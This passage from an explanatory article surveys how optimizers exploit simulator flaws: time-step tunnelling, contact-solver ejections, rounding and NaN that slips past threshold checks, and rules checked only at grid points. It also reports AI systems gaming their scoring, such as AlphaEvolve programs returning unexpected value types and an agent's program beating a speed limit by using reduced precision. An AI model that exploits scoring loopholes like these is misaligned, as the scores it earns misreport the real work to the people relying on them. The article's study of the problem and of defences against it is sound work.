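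Other controllers tolerate the change well. *ODE Policy* (2026) trained a robot controller at 20 decisions a second. It succeeded in 94.8 per cent of trials at that rate, 93.3 per cent at 40 and 92.5 per cent at 80. This controller outputs a continuous path of motion, so a higher rate only samples the path more finely. *DriveMLP* (2026) trained a simulated driver that repeated each action for ten steps, or one second, then tested it with a new action at every step, or ten decisions a second. Training at one decision a second gave better results than training at two, although two is closer to the test rate.

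*Towards Real-time Control of a CartPole System on a Quantum Computer* (Ngo, Mehtola and colleagues, 2026) found that the decision rate during testing mattered more than the rate during training when balancing a pole on a cart. Faster decisions consistently helped. A lower score at a new decision rate is therefore weak evidence of an exploit.

### Halving the step

A more useful test halves the physics step and keeps the decision rate the same. If a simulator takes four 5-millisecond steps per decision, the test takes eight 2.5-millisecond steps. Some software counts the interval between decisions in physics steps, so the user has to double that count. Otherwise the test changes both the physics step and the decision rate. If the simulator chooses its own step, as Cheney's did, the user also has to set the step manually.

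The test works well when the gain depends strongly on the step. A small body moving at 30 metres per second can cross the 10-centimetre wall with a 4-millisecond step. With a 2-millisecond step it moves only 6 centimetres at a time, so at least one computed state must lie inside the wall. At 60 metres per second it could still get through with a 2-millisecond step, and exposing the exploit reliably would take another halving. Halving the step also reduces integration errors. For the limb that swings five times a second under explicit Euler, reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.005 seconds cuts the energy growth over one second from a factor of 12,000 to about 130.

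A score that doesn't come from exploiting time-step error should change little and converge as the step shrinks. If a robot walks 10.2 metres at the original step, 10.1 at half that step and 10.05 at a quarter, the true distance in the model is probably about 10. But a score that converges can still be wrong, because an agent can exploit a motor with no torque limit or a force with the wrong sign at any step size.

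When comparing runs with different physics steps, physical quantities such as distance are safer to use than the total reward, because the reward may depend on the step. *PhySA* (2026) retrained a simulated humanoid with a coarser physics step and the same decision rate. Spikes in acceleration at contacts then dominated the measure of how smoothly it moved, so a change in that measure would not show that the humanoid had cheated.

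A single comparison between two simulations is uninformative when the motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Tumbling bodies and repeated impacts often behave this way. If differences double every 0.15 seconds, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about a metre in three seconds. Two accurate simulations will then disagree about where the robot ends up, and the difference between their scores may be due to chance.

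Averages can still be informative. Suppose a tester runs a controller from 100 slightly different starting states at each step size, and the distances have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.14 metres, so a drop of half a metre would be unlikely to arise by chance. It might still mean only that the controller had adapted to the exact timing of simulated contacts. Retraining at the shorter step can help settle this. If the new controller reaches the old score by a similar motion, the original gain probably did not depend on the coarse step.

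Testers can also restart the simulator from states saved during the original run and compare the original step with half the step over only the next tenth of a second, before small differences grow much. In that time, explicit Euler multiplies the fast limb's energy by about 2.6 at the original step and 1.6 at half the step, a clear difference even if the full motion is chaotic.

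## Why do simulators throw overlapping objects apart?

Simulated bodies often overlap before the contact solver can act, as when a falling ball ends up inside the floor. Real solid bodies never overlap, so Newton's laws don't specify how fast a simulator should separate overlapping bodies. The engine's designers have to choose a speed, and a poor choice can add a lot of spurious energy even when the overlap is small.

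### Springs, hard constraints and soft constraints

The simplest contact solvers treat an overlap as a compressed spring, an approach called the penalty method. Suppose the ground has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre and a part appears 2 centimetres deep in it. The spring pushes back with 2,000 newtons and stores ½ × 100,000 × 0.02² = 20 joules, enough to lift a 1-kilogram part 2 metres.

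The part gains energy because it gets 2 centimetres deep without doing the 20 joules of work needed to compress the spring that far. A 1-kilogram part moving down at 2 metres per second carries 2 joules, enough to compress an exactly simulated spring by about 6 millimetres. But with a time step of 0.01 seconds, the part can be just above the ground in one state and 2 centimetres deep in the next. The simulator then applies the spring's force of 2,000 newtons for a whole step, which changes the part's velocity by 20 metres per second, so it leaves the ground at about 18 metres per second with 162 joules. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the part gets at most 2 millimetres deep before the first push, and the spring holds at most 0.2 joules.

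Other solvers treat contact as a hard constraint and compute whatever force will stop the bodies from moving further into each other. If f is the force at a contact and v is the speed at which the bodies separate there, the solver requires

f ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and f × v = 0

At a contact, the force can push the bodies apart but not pull them together, the bodies cannot move closer together, and the force is zero if they are separating. Finding forces that meet these conditions is called a complementarity problem. Each contact is either pushing or separating, so ten contacts have 1,024 possible combinations. Each force also affects the others, so engines usually start with a guess and improve it repeatedly instead of trying every combination.

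These conditions stop an overlap from growing but do not remove it, so engines add a correction. MathEngine, which Taylor and Massey used for their exploding creatures, had one called Baumgarte stabilization, according to *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*. In its basic form, this replaces v ≥ 0 with v ≥ βp/h, where p is the depth of the overlap, h is the time step and β is the fraction to remove per step. If β = 1 and h = 0.004 seconds, a 2-centimetre overlap requires a separation speed of 5 metres per second, and the body can keep that speed after the overlap has gone. A heavy body gains more energy than a light one because the required speed is the same for both. If the overlap was there from the start, a shorter step also makes the push faster. At 0.001 seconds, the same 2 centimetres require 20 metres per second.

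MuJoCo softens the constraint. For a single contact, its documentation gives the rule

a₁ + d(bv + kr) = (1 − d)a₀

where a₀ is the acceleration without the contact, a₁ is the acceleration with it, r is the distance between the surfaces (negative if they overlap) and v is the rate at which r changes. The constants b and k describe a damped spring, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the engine enforces the constraint. By default, the spring has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so an overlap disappears over several steps. The disadvantage is that a steady push produces a lasting overlap. At the default settings, a push that would accelerate a free object at 100 m/s² holds it about 2 millimetres inside a wall.

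### Jumping creatures and vanishing ramps

According to Lehman and colleagues, a jumping creature triggered the fault in Sims's collision code by knocking the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, which threw it into the air. They do not describe the faulty code. Equal and opposite forces between the two parts could not by themselves have lifted the creature's centre of mass, so either the solver applied unequal forces or the collision drove a limb against the ground, which pushed the creature up. Unequal forces are plausible, because Sims also described creatures that moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, using a fault in how his simulator conserved momentum.

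The system Sims published shortens the time step when necessary to keep new overlaps below a tolerance. A search over body shapes can also easily produce creatures whose parts overlap from the start. Before scoring a creature, the system runs a short simulation to push any overlapping parts apart, and it discards the creature if they still overlap afterwards.

The same hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes also exploited contact errors. In the game, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), hiders built shelters from boxes and walls, and seekers used ramps to climb over them. The hiders earned a point while all of them were hidden and lost one while any was visible, so they gained by depriving the seekers of ramps. Some hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that, at just the right angle, the ramp went through the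 wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers found a contact exploit too. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

None of these accounts gives the forces or the depth of the overlaps. Soft contact probably explains the lost ramps, since a sustained push can hold an object partly inside a wall. If the ramp gets far enough in, the shortest way out may be through the far side, and the solver would help push it out of the play area. In that case, the hiders exploited a contact force that was too weak, rather than one that was too strong as in the seekers' launch.

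In a simpler version of the game, the researchers penalised agents for taking objects outside the environment. The penalty removes the incentive to get rid of ramps but does not change the contact solver, so agents could still push objects through walls if they benefited from it in some other way.

### A can thrown out of a basket

The best-measured contact error comes from robot benchmarks, where it lowered controllers' scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (October 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a plug-in that audits a benchmark while it runs. In one episode, a robot placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can gained 2.4 joules and flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The launch happened between two camera frames,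 so the video shows the can flying but not what launched it.

SimuGuard records every body's position and speed, every contact and every motor command at each physics step. Recording does not alter the simulation: with the monitor on or off, the paths of all 59 bodies in a test were identical. It then looks for suspicious motion in three stages:

1. It finds objects that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, are moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. Within 240 milliseconds, the object must also travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
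2. It discards motion that gravity explains. An object that has dropped 20 centimetres should reach about 2 metres per second, and the detector keeps the event only if the peak speed is more than 1.5 times that.
3. It discards motion that the robot passed on through another object, as when a robot shoves a basket with bread inside it. The bread must move at least 1.5 times as fast as the basket did.

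The researchers call the remaining events contact artifacts. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult cases that the detector had not flagged. The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where 26 and 30 per cent of the flags people checked were real artifacts.

SimuGuard looks for causes by replaying an episode with one setting changed. Each replay has to start from the first step, because PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, keeps information about contacts that a saved state does not restore. Runs resumed from saved states drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres, but replays from the start matched the recordings exactly in all 96 failed episodes tested, over 2.42 million steps. The researchers could then change a setting 0.1 seconds before an ejection, knowing that everything earlier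 was identical.

### The overlap that did not exist

Across 99 artifacts on the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between can and basket. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, it reported contacts between pieces that were not touching. The two pieces were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began, and the can moved less than a millimetre during the step.

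PhysX measures the distance between convex shapes with GJK, an algorithm that closes in on their nearest points using points, line segments and triangles. A triangle with almost no area is useless for this, so the code replaces it with a segment. In PhysX 5.3.1, the replacement happens whenever

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. The cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the code rejects any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres. The number 2⁻²³ describes the relative precision of single-precision arithmetic, but here the code compares it with a quantity in metres to the fourth power. The test therefore depends on the size of the objects, and the small pieces of a thin basket wall fail it.

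With the triangle gone, GJK can stop early and return points that are not the nearest. The contact code then chooses a face on the wrong side of a thin piece and reports the gap plus the piece's thickness as an overlap. For the can that reached 22 metres per second, the code reported a gap of 21 millimetres as an overlap of 27.5 millimetres. The solver removed the whole overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the measured velocity change of 4.36.

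PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 square millimetres. The researchers ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts and four real ones. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts with the old threshold but none with the new one, and the real contacts kept their depth.

They also tested how engines respond when an overlap is real. They placed the can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket. In most of these, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled 4 centimetres.

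| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default 20 ms time constant | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
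| MuJoCo, 8 ms time constant | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. Extra iterations normally make a contact solution more accurate, but here they probably made the solver satisfy an unreasonable constraint more fully. MuJoCo's advantage also depends on its settings. With stiffer contact, it threw the can in 42 per cent of positions.

### What the error did to the scores

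The researchers audited two robot controllers on RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on PhysX. LingBot-VA predicts future video together with the robot's actions, and HyVLA turns images and written instructions into actions. On five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. Of HyVLA's 10 failures on the same five tasks, 6 contained an artifact.

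An artifact in a failed episode did not always cause the failure. The researchers replayed LingBot-VA's flagged episodes with the ejected object's separation speed limited to 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes became failures. The estimated success rate on the five tasks therefore rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. The same limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without artifacts.

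The error mostly hurt these controllers, and there is no evidence that they learned to cause it. The audit tested finished controllers, so an ejection that happened to help during the test could not reinforce the behavior that caused it. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations follow a plan and learn nothing, yet 16 of their 22 failures on the can task also contained an ejection. A search rewarded for throwing objects far could exploit this error, but nobody has run that experiment with it.

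In the repaired engine, with the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine, and its episodes with artifacts fell from 12 to none. HyVLA's successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its episodes with artifacts fell from 40 to one. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's score hardly changed, with 719 successes out of 780 in the repaired engine and 721 in the original. The repair also changed which model looked best. HyVLA had ranked first of five models in the original engine but fourth on a real robot. After the repair, the correlation between simulated and real rankings rose from 0.40 to 0.97, which is encouraging but based on only five models.

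Limiting the separation speed throughout an episode was a worse remedy. The limit changes ordinary contacts as well as preventing violent ejections. It helped with the can, but LingBot-VA's success rate on a task with other objects and a basket fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

The smaller threshold does not fix every contact error either. On RoboDojo, the GPU version of PhysX produced similar false contacts from a different part of the code. On RoboLab, researchers looked for objects that moved with a gripper after it had opened. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes and checked 20 by eye. In 10, the object was stuck to the open gripper or passed through it. An optimizer could exploit this sticking to carry objects without learning to grip them. These controllers gained little, since only five of the flagged episodes succeeded.

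Some overlaps are already present in a benchmark's stored starting positions. In LIBERO, which runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored positions put objects inside the floor or table, by up to 37.7 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they come to rest before the robot acts. The controller tested succeeded in 96.2 per cent of the episodes that began with an overlap and 94.8 per cent of the others.

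### Never letting bodies overlap

Another approach is to prevent overlaps altogether. Rigid IPC, a simulator from 2021, guarantees that no step ends with bodies intersecting, so there is no overlap to turn into speed. It gives each pair of nearby surfaces a repulsive energy that rises without limit as the distance between them approaches zero, and it checks the path of every proposed movement for collisions.

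SimuGuard ran 13 of Rigid IPC's test scenes in three simulators. In one scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. PhysX let them overlap by 32 millimetres and then threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second, almost five times the speed free fall could explain. The smaller GJK threshold made no difference, because this overlap was real. In Rigid IPC the cubes came to rest, and no body exceeded 3.04 metres per second. Rigid IPC kept bodies more than 0.09 millimetres apart in all 13 scenes. MuJoCo also passed all 13 tests, though it doesn't guarantee that bodies won't overlap.

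Rigid IPC can guarantee that objects never overlap only if they start without overlaps, so someone would first have to correct LIBERO's 650 positions. It also takes much more computation than the engines roboticists use for training. For a search that runs millions of trials, a practical compromise is to train in a fast engine and rerun the best candidates in an intersection-free one, where any candidate whose advantage came from ejections should lose it.

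### Learning to close a bad drawer

Overlap can also cause errors in objects with moving parts, such as staplers and cabinets. Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, compared four ways of setting the masses, joint stiffness, damping and starting positions of such objects. One used hand-made models, two used estimates from a vision-language model, and the fourth, Pham's Asset2Sim, corrected such estimates with feedback from a simulator. Asset2Sim accepts a new joint position only if it reduces the overlap between an object's parts. When the estimates came from a single query without this check, parts of a stapler took an unrealistic position, and abnormal internal forces pushed the robot's gripper away.

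Pham then trained simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning on nine tasks. Success averaged 97.5 per cent with Asset2Sim's objects, 45.7 per cent with averaged estimates, and 11.1 per cent with each of the other two. On one task, closing a cabinet drawer, every version reached 100 per cent. Three of the four drawers behaved implausibly, either resisting the push or bouncing back and oscillating, but the trained arms still closed them by pushing repeatedly.

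Pham takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning can exploit simulator artifacts. It shows more clearly that an agent can succeed despite implausible dynamics, so a high success rate doesn't show that the physics is right. The agent had to push repeatedly against a drawer that sprang back, yet it scored no higher than an agent with a good drawer. On the other tasks, bad joints mostly prevented learning. The drawer error therefore made the task harder, like the error that threw the can, whereas Sims's jumpers scored higher because of their error.

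### When rigid bodies have no correct answer

Some contact errors would occur even in a program with no bugs and unlimited computing time. In 1895 the mathematician Paul Painlevé showed that the equations for rigid bodies with friction can have no solution, or more than one. His paradox assumes Coulomb friction, in which the friction on a sliding contact equals a coefficient μ times the normal force N, which holds the surfaces apart.

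Consider a uniform rod leaning at an angle θ to the floor, with its lower tip sliding ahead of its centre, like a piece of chalk that someone pushes across a board. The normal force pushes the tip up, but the friction it causes turns the rod and drives the tip down. Combining the two effects gives the tip's upward acceleration:

a = (N/m)(1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ) + b

where m is the rod's mass and b is the acceleration that the tip would have without the floor. As before, the solver needs N ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and N × a = 0.

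For a 1-kilogram rod at 63.4 degrees with μ = 1.5, the equation becomes a = −0.2N + b, so pushing harder on the tip drives it further down. If the rod is not rotating, b is −9.8 m/s², and no allowed force keeps the tip out of the floor. If it is rotating fast enough that b is 2 m/s², there are two solutions. The tip can lift off with no force on it, or a force of 10 newtons can hold it on the floor. The paradox requires μ to exceed 4/3 for this rod, which is high for most materials. Some jointed mechanisms have lower thresholds.

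A real rod bends slightly at the tip, and how it bends determines what happens, but the rigid model leaves this out. Many engines avoid the case with no solution by computing the total push over a whole time step and letting velocities change abruptly, so the tip can stop sliding at once. When there are two solutions, the engine returns one, and the choice can depend on something as arbitrary as the solver's initial guess. An optimizer could come to rely on that choice. A formal world model could instead include both outcomes. MuJoCo's softened equations have exactly one solution, but they allow small overlaps and let gripped objects slip slowly.

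Some solvers also simplify friction. In the Coulomb model, maximum friction is the same in every direction, but these solvers approximate that limit with a four-sided pyramid to make the calculation easier. If the pyramid fits inside the true limit, friction reaches full strength in four directions and only 71 per cent of it halfway between them. A search could therefore increase a robot's grip just by turning its feet. Le Lidec and colleagues (2023), whom *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* cites, found that contact models generally lose some physical consistency to keep the problem tractable.

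Engines therefore disagree even when their code has no bugs. The same paper cites Acosta and colleagues (2022), who found that engines disagreed on recorded real impacts. In the citing paper's own test, a can that started 2 centimetres deep in a basket floor came out at 4.20 metres per second in PhysX, 1.05 in MuJoCo and 1.02 in Bullet. Rerunning a suspicious controller in a second engine is a useful check, because a gain that depends on one engine's way of removing overlaps should shrink or disappear. However, a lower score alone does not prove an exploit, as with a halved time step.

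## What can be gained from rounding and overflow?

Computers store most physical quantities as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets their size. PhysX's faulty triangle threshold came from a programmer's attempt to guard against the limits of this format, but an optimizer can also exploit the limits directly. Rounding can freeze a body that should be moving, and an invalid number can cause a simulator to give an impossible landing a perfect score.

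### The gaps between numbers

The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. With seven decimal digits, a computer could store 1.234567 or 123,456.7 but not 123,456.78. The gap between neighbouring storable numbers therefore grows with their size, doubling at every power of two. The gap is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre for positions between 1 and 2 metres from the origin, and 7.8 millimetres at 100 kilometres.

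Suppose a body 100 kilometres from the origin moves outward at 0.5 metres per second, with a time step of 4 milliseconds. Each step should move it 2 millimetres, but that is less than half the gap between neighbouring positions the computer can store, so the new position is rounded back to the old one and the body stays still. Its stored velocity doesn't change, so a controller scored on velocity would keep earning reward without the body ever reaching the obstacle in front of it.

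At 1 metre per second, the same body should move 4 millimetres per step. That is just over half the gap, so rounding moves it the full 7.8 millimetres and it travels at 1.95 metres per second. An optimizer scored on distance could nearly double its score by finding this speed. Halving the step would expose the exploit, because the body should then move only 2 millimetres per step, which rounds to zero, and it would stop. But shortening the step further would not make the result converge on the right answer, because even faster bodies would then stop moving.

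Rounding offers little gain near the origin. If every rounding went the right way at 250 steps a second, a body 1 to 2 metres out would gain 15 micrometres per second at most, compared with 0.98 metres per second at 100 kilometres. At moderate distances, rounding mainly affects slow movements. Suppose an engine arranges 4,096 robots in a square grid, 5 metres apart, with one corner at the origin. The farthest robot is 315 metres out along each axis, where the gap between representable positions is 0.03 millimetres. An object sliding out of its gripper at less than 3.8 millimetres per second would stay in place, so a grip that should fail would hold.

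### Lost digits

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error, a problem called cancellation. For example, 1,234.567 − 1,234.565 leaves 0.002, which has only one significant digit. Contact solvers often do this because they calculate the depth of an overlap as the difference between two positions. If a robot presses 5 millimetres into a wall that is 100 kilometres from the origin and has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the wall should push back with 500 newtons. But the rounded positions are either identical or 7.8 millimetres apart, so the force is either zero or 781 newtons.

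The order in which a program adds numbers can also change the result. Suppose a part weighs 1 newton, and a solver adds that weight to an upward force of 100 million newtons and an equal downward force. Single-precision numbers of that size are 8 newtons apart. If the program adds the weight to one of the large forces first, the weight is lost to rounding, the total is zero and the part would hover. If it cancels the large forces first, the total is 1 newton and the part would fall.

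In chaotic calculations, such differences soon grow. *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) examines Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks. Computing one expression in a different order made 60,000-step runs diverge and changed one estimated quantity by a factor of two. An exploit that depends on the last digit may therefore fail on another processor, so rerunning it on a second machine is an easy way to test for that dependence.

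### Infinity and invalid values

The largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and calculations that exceed it return infinity. A calculation with no meaningful answer returns NaN ("not a number"). Integers instead wrap around. A 16-bit counter goes from 65,535 to zero, and score counters in some old games wrap similarly.

| Single-precision calculation | Result | Possible effect in a simulator |
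|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ | Infinity | A large but finite quantity loses its value |
| 1 ÷ infinity | 0 | A force divided by an overflowed length vanishes |
| Infinity − infinity | NaN | Two opposing forces give an invalid total |
| NaN > 360,000 | False | A check for excessive force finds nothing wrong |

The last row is the most useful to an optimizer. Many scoring programs apply a penalty only if a value exceeds a limit, and NaN never exceeds anything. Almost any arithmetic involving NaN also gives NaN, so one invalid motor command can corrupt a robot's whole state.

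### A landing without braking

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used evolution to write programs that stop aircraft as they land (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998). The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program controls the brakes on the drums. After every 10 metres of cable, the program received the length of cable unwound and the speed of the drum, and set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weighed 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop them within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g or overloading the hook. Each failure added a penalty, so a perfect program would score zero.

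According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

Two accounts of the simulator's fault differ. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, write that the programs made the force calculation overflow when the hook caught the cable. Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero, so an enormous force counted as zero and the landing scored as perfectly gentle. But Feldt's 2002 report, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, says that the programs returned NaN in a specific simulation state, after which the simulator reached its goal without the programs expending any energy. The whole population soon used this trick, and Feldt easily spotted the fault by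 tracing one simulated landing. He fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

The 2002 account is probably more accurate. Feldt wrote it much closer to the event, and his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), which Lehman and colleagues cite, includes the same report. The account also fits the software better, because the simulator was written in Java, where floating-point numbers overflow to infinity and only integers wrap. Both accounts could still be partly right, because a calculation that overflows to infinity and then subtracts one infinity from another produces NaN.

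Feldt doesn't explain how NaN earned a perfect score, but the simulator's stopping condition could account for it. Suppose the simulator runs only while the aircraft's speed is greater than zero. A program leaves the brakes off until the aircraft reaches the target distance, then returns NaN as the brake pressure. The speed becomes NaN, the test "speed > 0" is false, and the simulation ends with the aircraft at the target distance and no force recorded. This would explain why the trick worked only in a specific state and used no energy.

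A check for too little force would have caught this exploit. The heaviest landings involved 88.1 million joules, and removing that energy within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. Feldt's published results also give reason to suspect a perfect score. He tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each, and the best failed 392 times and the worst 3,609. In his 1998 paper, he warns that the software used to evaluate programs is "a single point of failure". None of the programs in a larger set of 400, described in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), exceeded the cable's force limit.

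### Later cases

Of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues class as unintended debugging, only Feldt's involves a physics simulator's arithmetic. Well-documented later cases in physics simulators are hard to find. The cartwheeling cheetahs caused a numerical overflow, but the overflow seems to have broken the simulation rather than raised their scores. There may be more rounding exploits than have been published, since researchers often fix such faults without reporting them. Feldt quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley as saying that the bugs "are never reported in any publication".

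Similar exploits occur outside physics simulators. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas, a neural network learned to win a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by playing extremely distant moves. Lehman and colleagues report that opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. The network could output such distant moves because its output units used an exponential function.

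AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, reports that its programs sometimes earned high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. This is closer to Feldt's case, because the scoring code accepted an output that it should have rejected.

Low precision can also make a program faster. *Omokage* (2026) tested AI agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors. One program for solving a matrix problem exceeded the study's estimated speed limit by using reduced precision. Like Cheney's soft robots, which could lengthen their own time step, this program controlled the accuracy of its own calculation.

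Some programs search for numbers that satisfy a set of equations by minimizing a score that should be zero only when every equation holds. *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (2026) warns that rounding can make these programs report a solution where none exists. For example, if the two sides of an equation differ by 10⁻³⁰, the squared difference is 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too small for single precision and becomes zero. The paper's own solver ends by measuring error as the number of gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and tightens the permitted error to zero.

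Other researchers deliberately search for rounding errors. *A Mathematics-Guided Approach to Floating-Point Error Detection* (2025) reviews tools that look for inputs causing large errors, and describes how to turn overflow detection into an optimization problem. *Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error with Herbgrind* (2017) examined 86 benchmark programs and found errors of more than 5 binary digits in 30 of them. A programmer could reduce the error in all 30 by rewriting a calculation. Losing 5 binary digits in double precision, a 64-bit format, still leaves about 14 correct decimal digits, so most physics scores would hardly change.

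### Checks, precision and coordinates

The easiest protection to add is a range check on every value that passes between the controller and the simulator. The check should accept a pressure only if it is between zero and the maximum, because a check that only rejects pressures above the maximum lets NaN through. A failed check should also give the candidate the worst possible score. If it only ends the trial, a candidate could use an invalid value to stop the simulation while its score is high.

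Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. At 100 kilometres, it reduces the gap between adjacent positions from 7.8 millimetres to about 15 trillionths of a metre, so the body moving at 0.5 metres per second moves correctly. But double-precision numbers take twice the memory, and many graphics processors handle them much more slowly. Double precision also raises the overflow limit to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, but NaN still passes a badly written check.

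Local coordinates can solve the distance problem without changing the number format. The engine measures each robot's position from a nearby reference point, and moves that point when the robot gets too far from it. If every coordinate stays below 16 metres, the gaps between adjacent single-precision values are at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. A tester can also move an entire scene, including the floor and obstacles, and run it again. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so a large change in the average score suggests that the controller depends on rounding.

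### Bounds and exact fractions

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. In the earlier example of a body moving at 0.5 metres per second, 100 kilometres from the origin, the lower bound has not moved after 250 steps and the upper bound has moved 1.95 metres. The correct movement is 0.5 metres. The interval is too wide to be a useful prediction, but it shows that the zero movement calculated with ordinary rounding is unreliable.

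Intervals can widen quickly in chaotic motion. If differences double every 0.15 seconds, an initial uncertainty equal to the gap between adjacent double-precision numbers at 100 kilometres grows to a metre in 5.4 seconds. Interval arithmetic is therefore better suited to short stretches of motion than to whole trials. On its own, it also bounds only rounding error, not the error from finite time steps.

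Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions of whole numbers. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are then exact, and there is no infinity or NaN to exploit. But the numerators and denominators can become enormous. If each step squares a velocity, as in a simple formula for drag, the number of digits roughly doubles per step. A 10-digit number would have more than 10 billion digits after 30 steps.

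It is more practical to search with ordinary floating-point numbers and use exact arithmetic only to check the final result. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, for a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Their search adjusted about 7 million parameters and lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Single-precision numbers near 2.37 are about 0.00000024 apart, so the improvement would span fewer than 700 gaps, and accumulated rounding error could matter. Later work has improved on the bound, but the checking method is still useful.

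Dupont and colleagues rounded the parameters to fractions and recalculated everything that depended on them exactly. The formulas also contained logarithms, which usually can't be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below its true value, whichever made the conditions harder to meet. For example, one condition required a total to be at least 8 × log₂ 7. Replacing log₂ 7, which is about 2.807355, with 2.80736 makes that requirement slightly stricter. The certified bound may be slightly worse than the one the search found, but rounding cannot make it better than is mathematically possible.

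## How do optimizers exploit coarse grids and sample points?

Stress varies continuously across a bridge, as sunlight does across a roof, but a computer can calculate them at only a finite number of places. Engineers usually choose these places in advance, as the corners of a mesh, a set of light rays or a list of test points. This spatial discretization causes little error if the quantity changes little between neighbouring points. But an optimizer chooses the design, so it can find one that breaks a rule only between those points, much as a fast body can pass through a wall between two time steps.

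### A rule checked at eleven points

Suppose a search has to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is f = 0. The scoring program calculates the average accurately, but checks for negative values only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The search can then propose

f(x) = −1000 sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between neighboring points it equals −1,000, and its average is −500. Replacing 1,000 with a million lowers the average to −500,000, so the false score has no limit.

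Testing the midpoints as well would expose this function. But if the search were rerun with all 21 points included in the score, it could switch to −1000 sin²(20πx), which also passes. A finer grid is therefore most useful as a final check that is kept out of the search. Random test points would catch both functions but could miss a narrower dip. If a function is negative on 1 per cent of the interval, 100 random points all miss the dip 37 per cent of the time, and a search that tries thousands of such functions will find many that pass.

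A slope bound, which limits how steeply the function can rise or fall, gives a guarantee. Suppose two neighbouring test points are a distance d apart, the function has values a and b there, and its slope never exceeds L in either direction. Between the points,

f ≥ (a + b − Ld)/2

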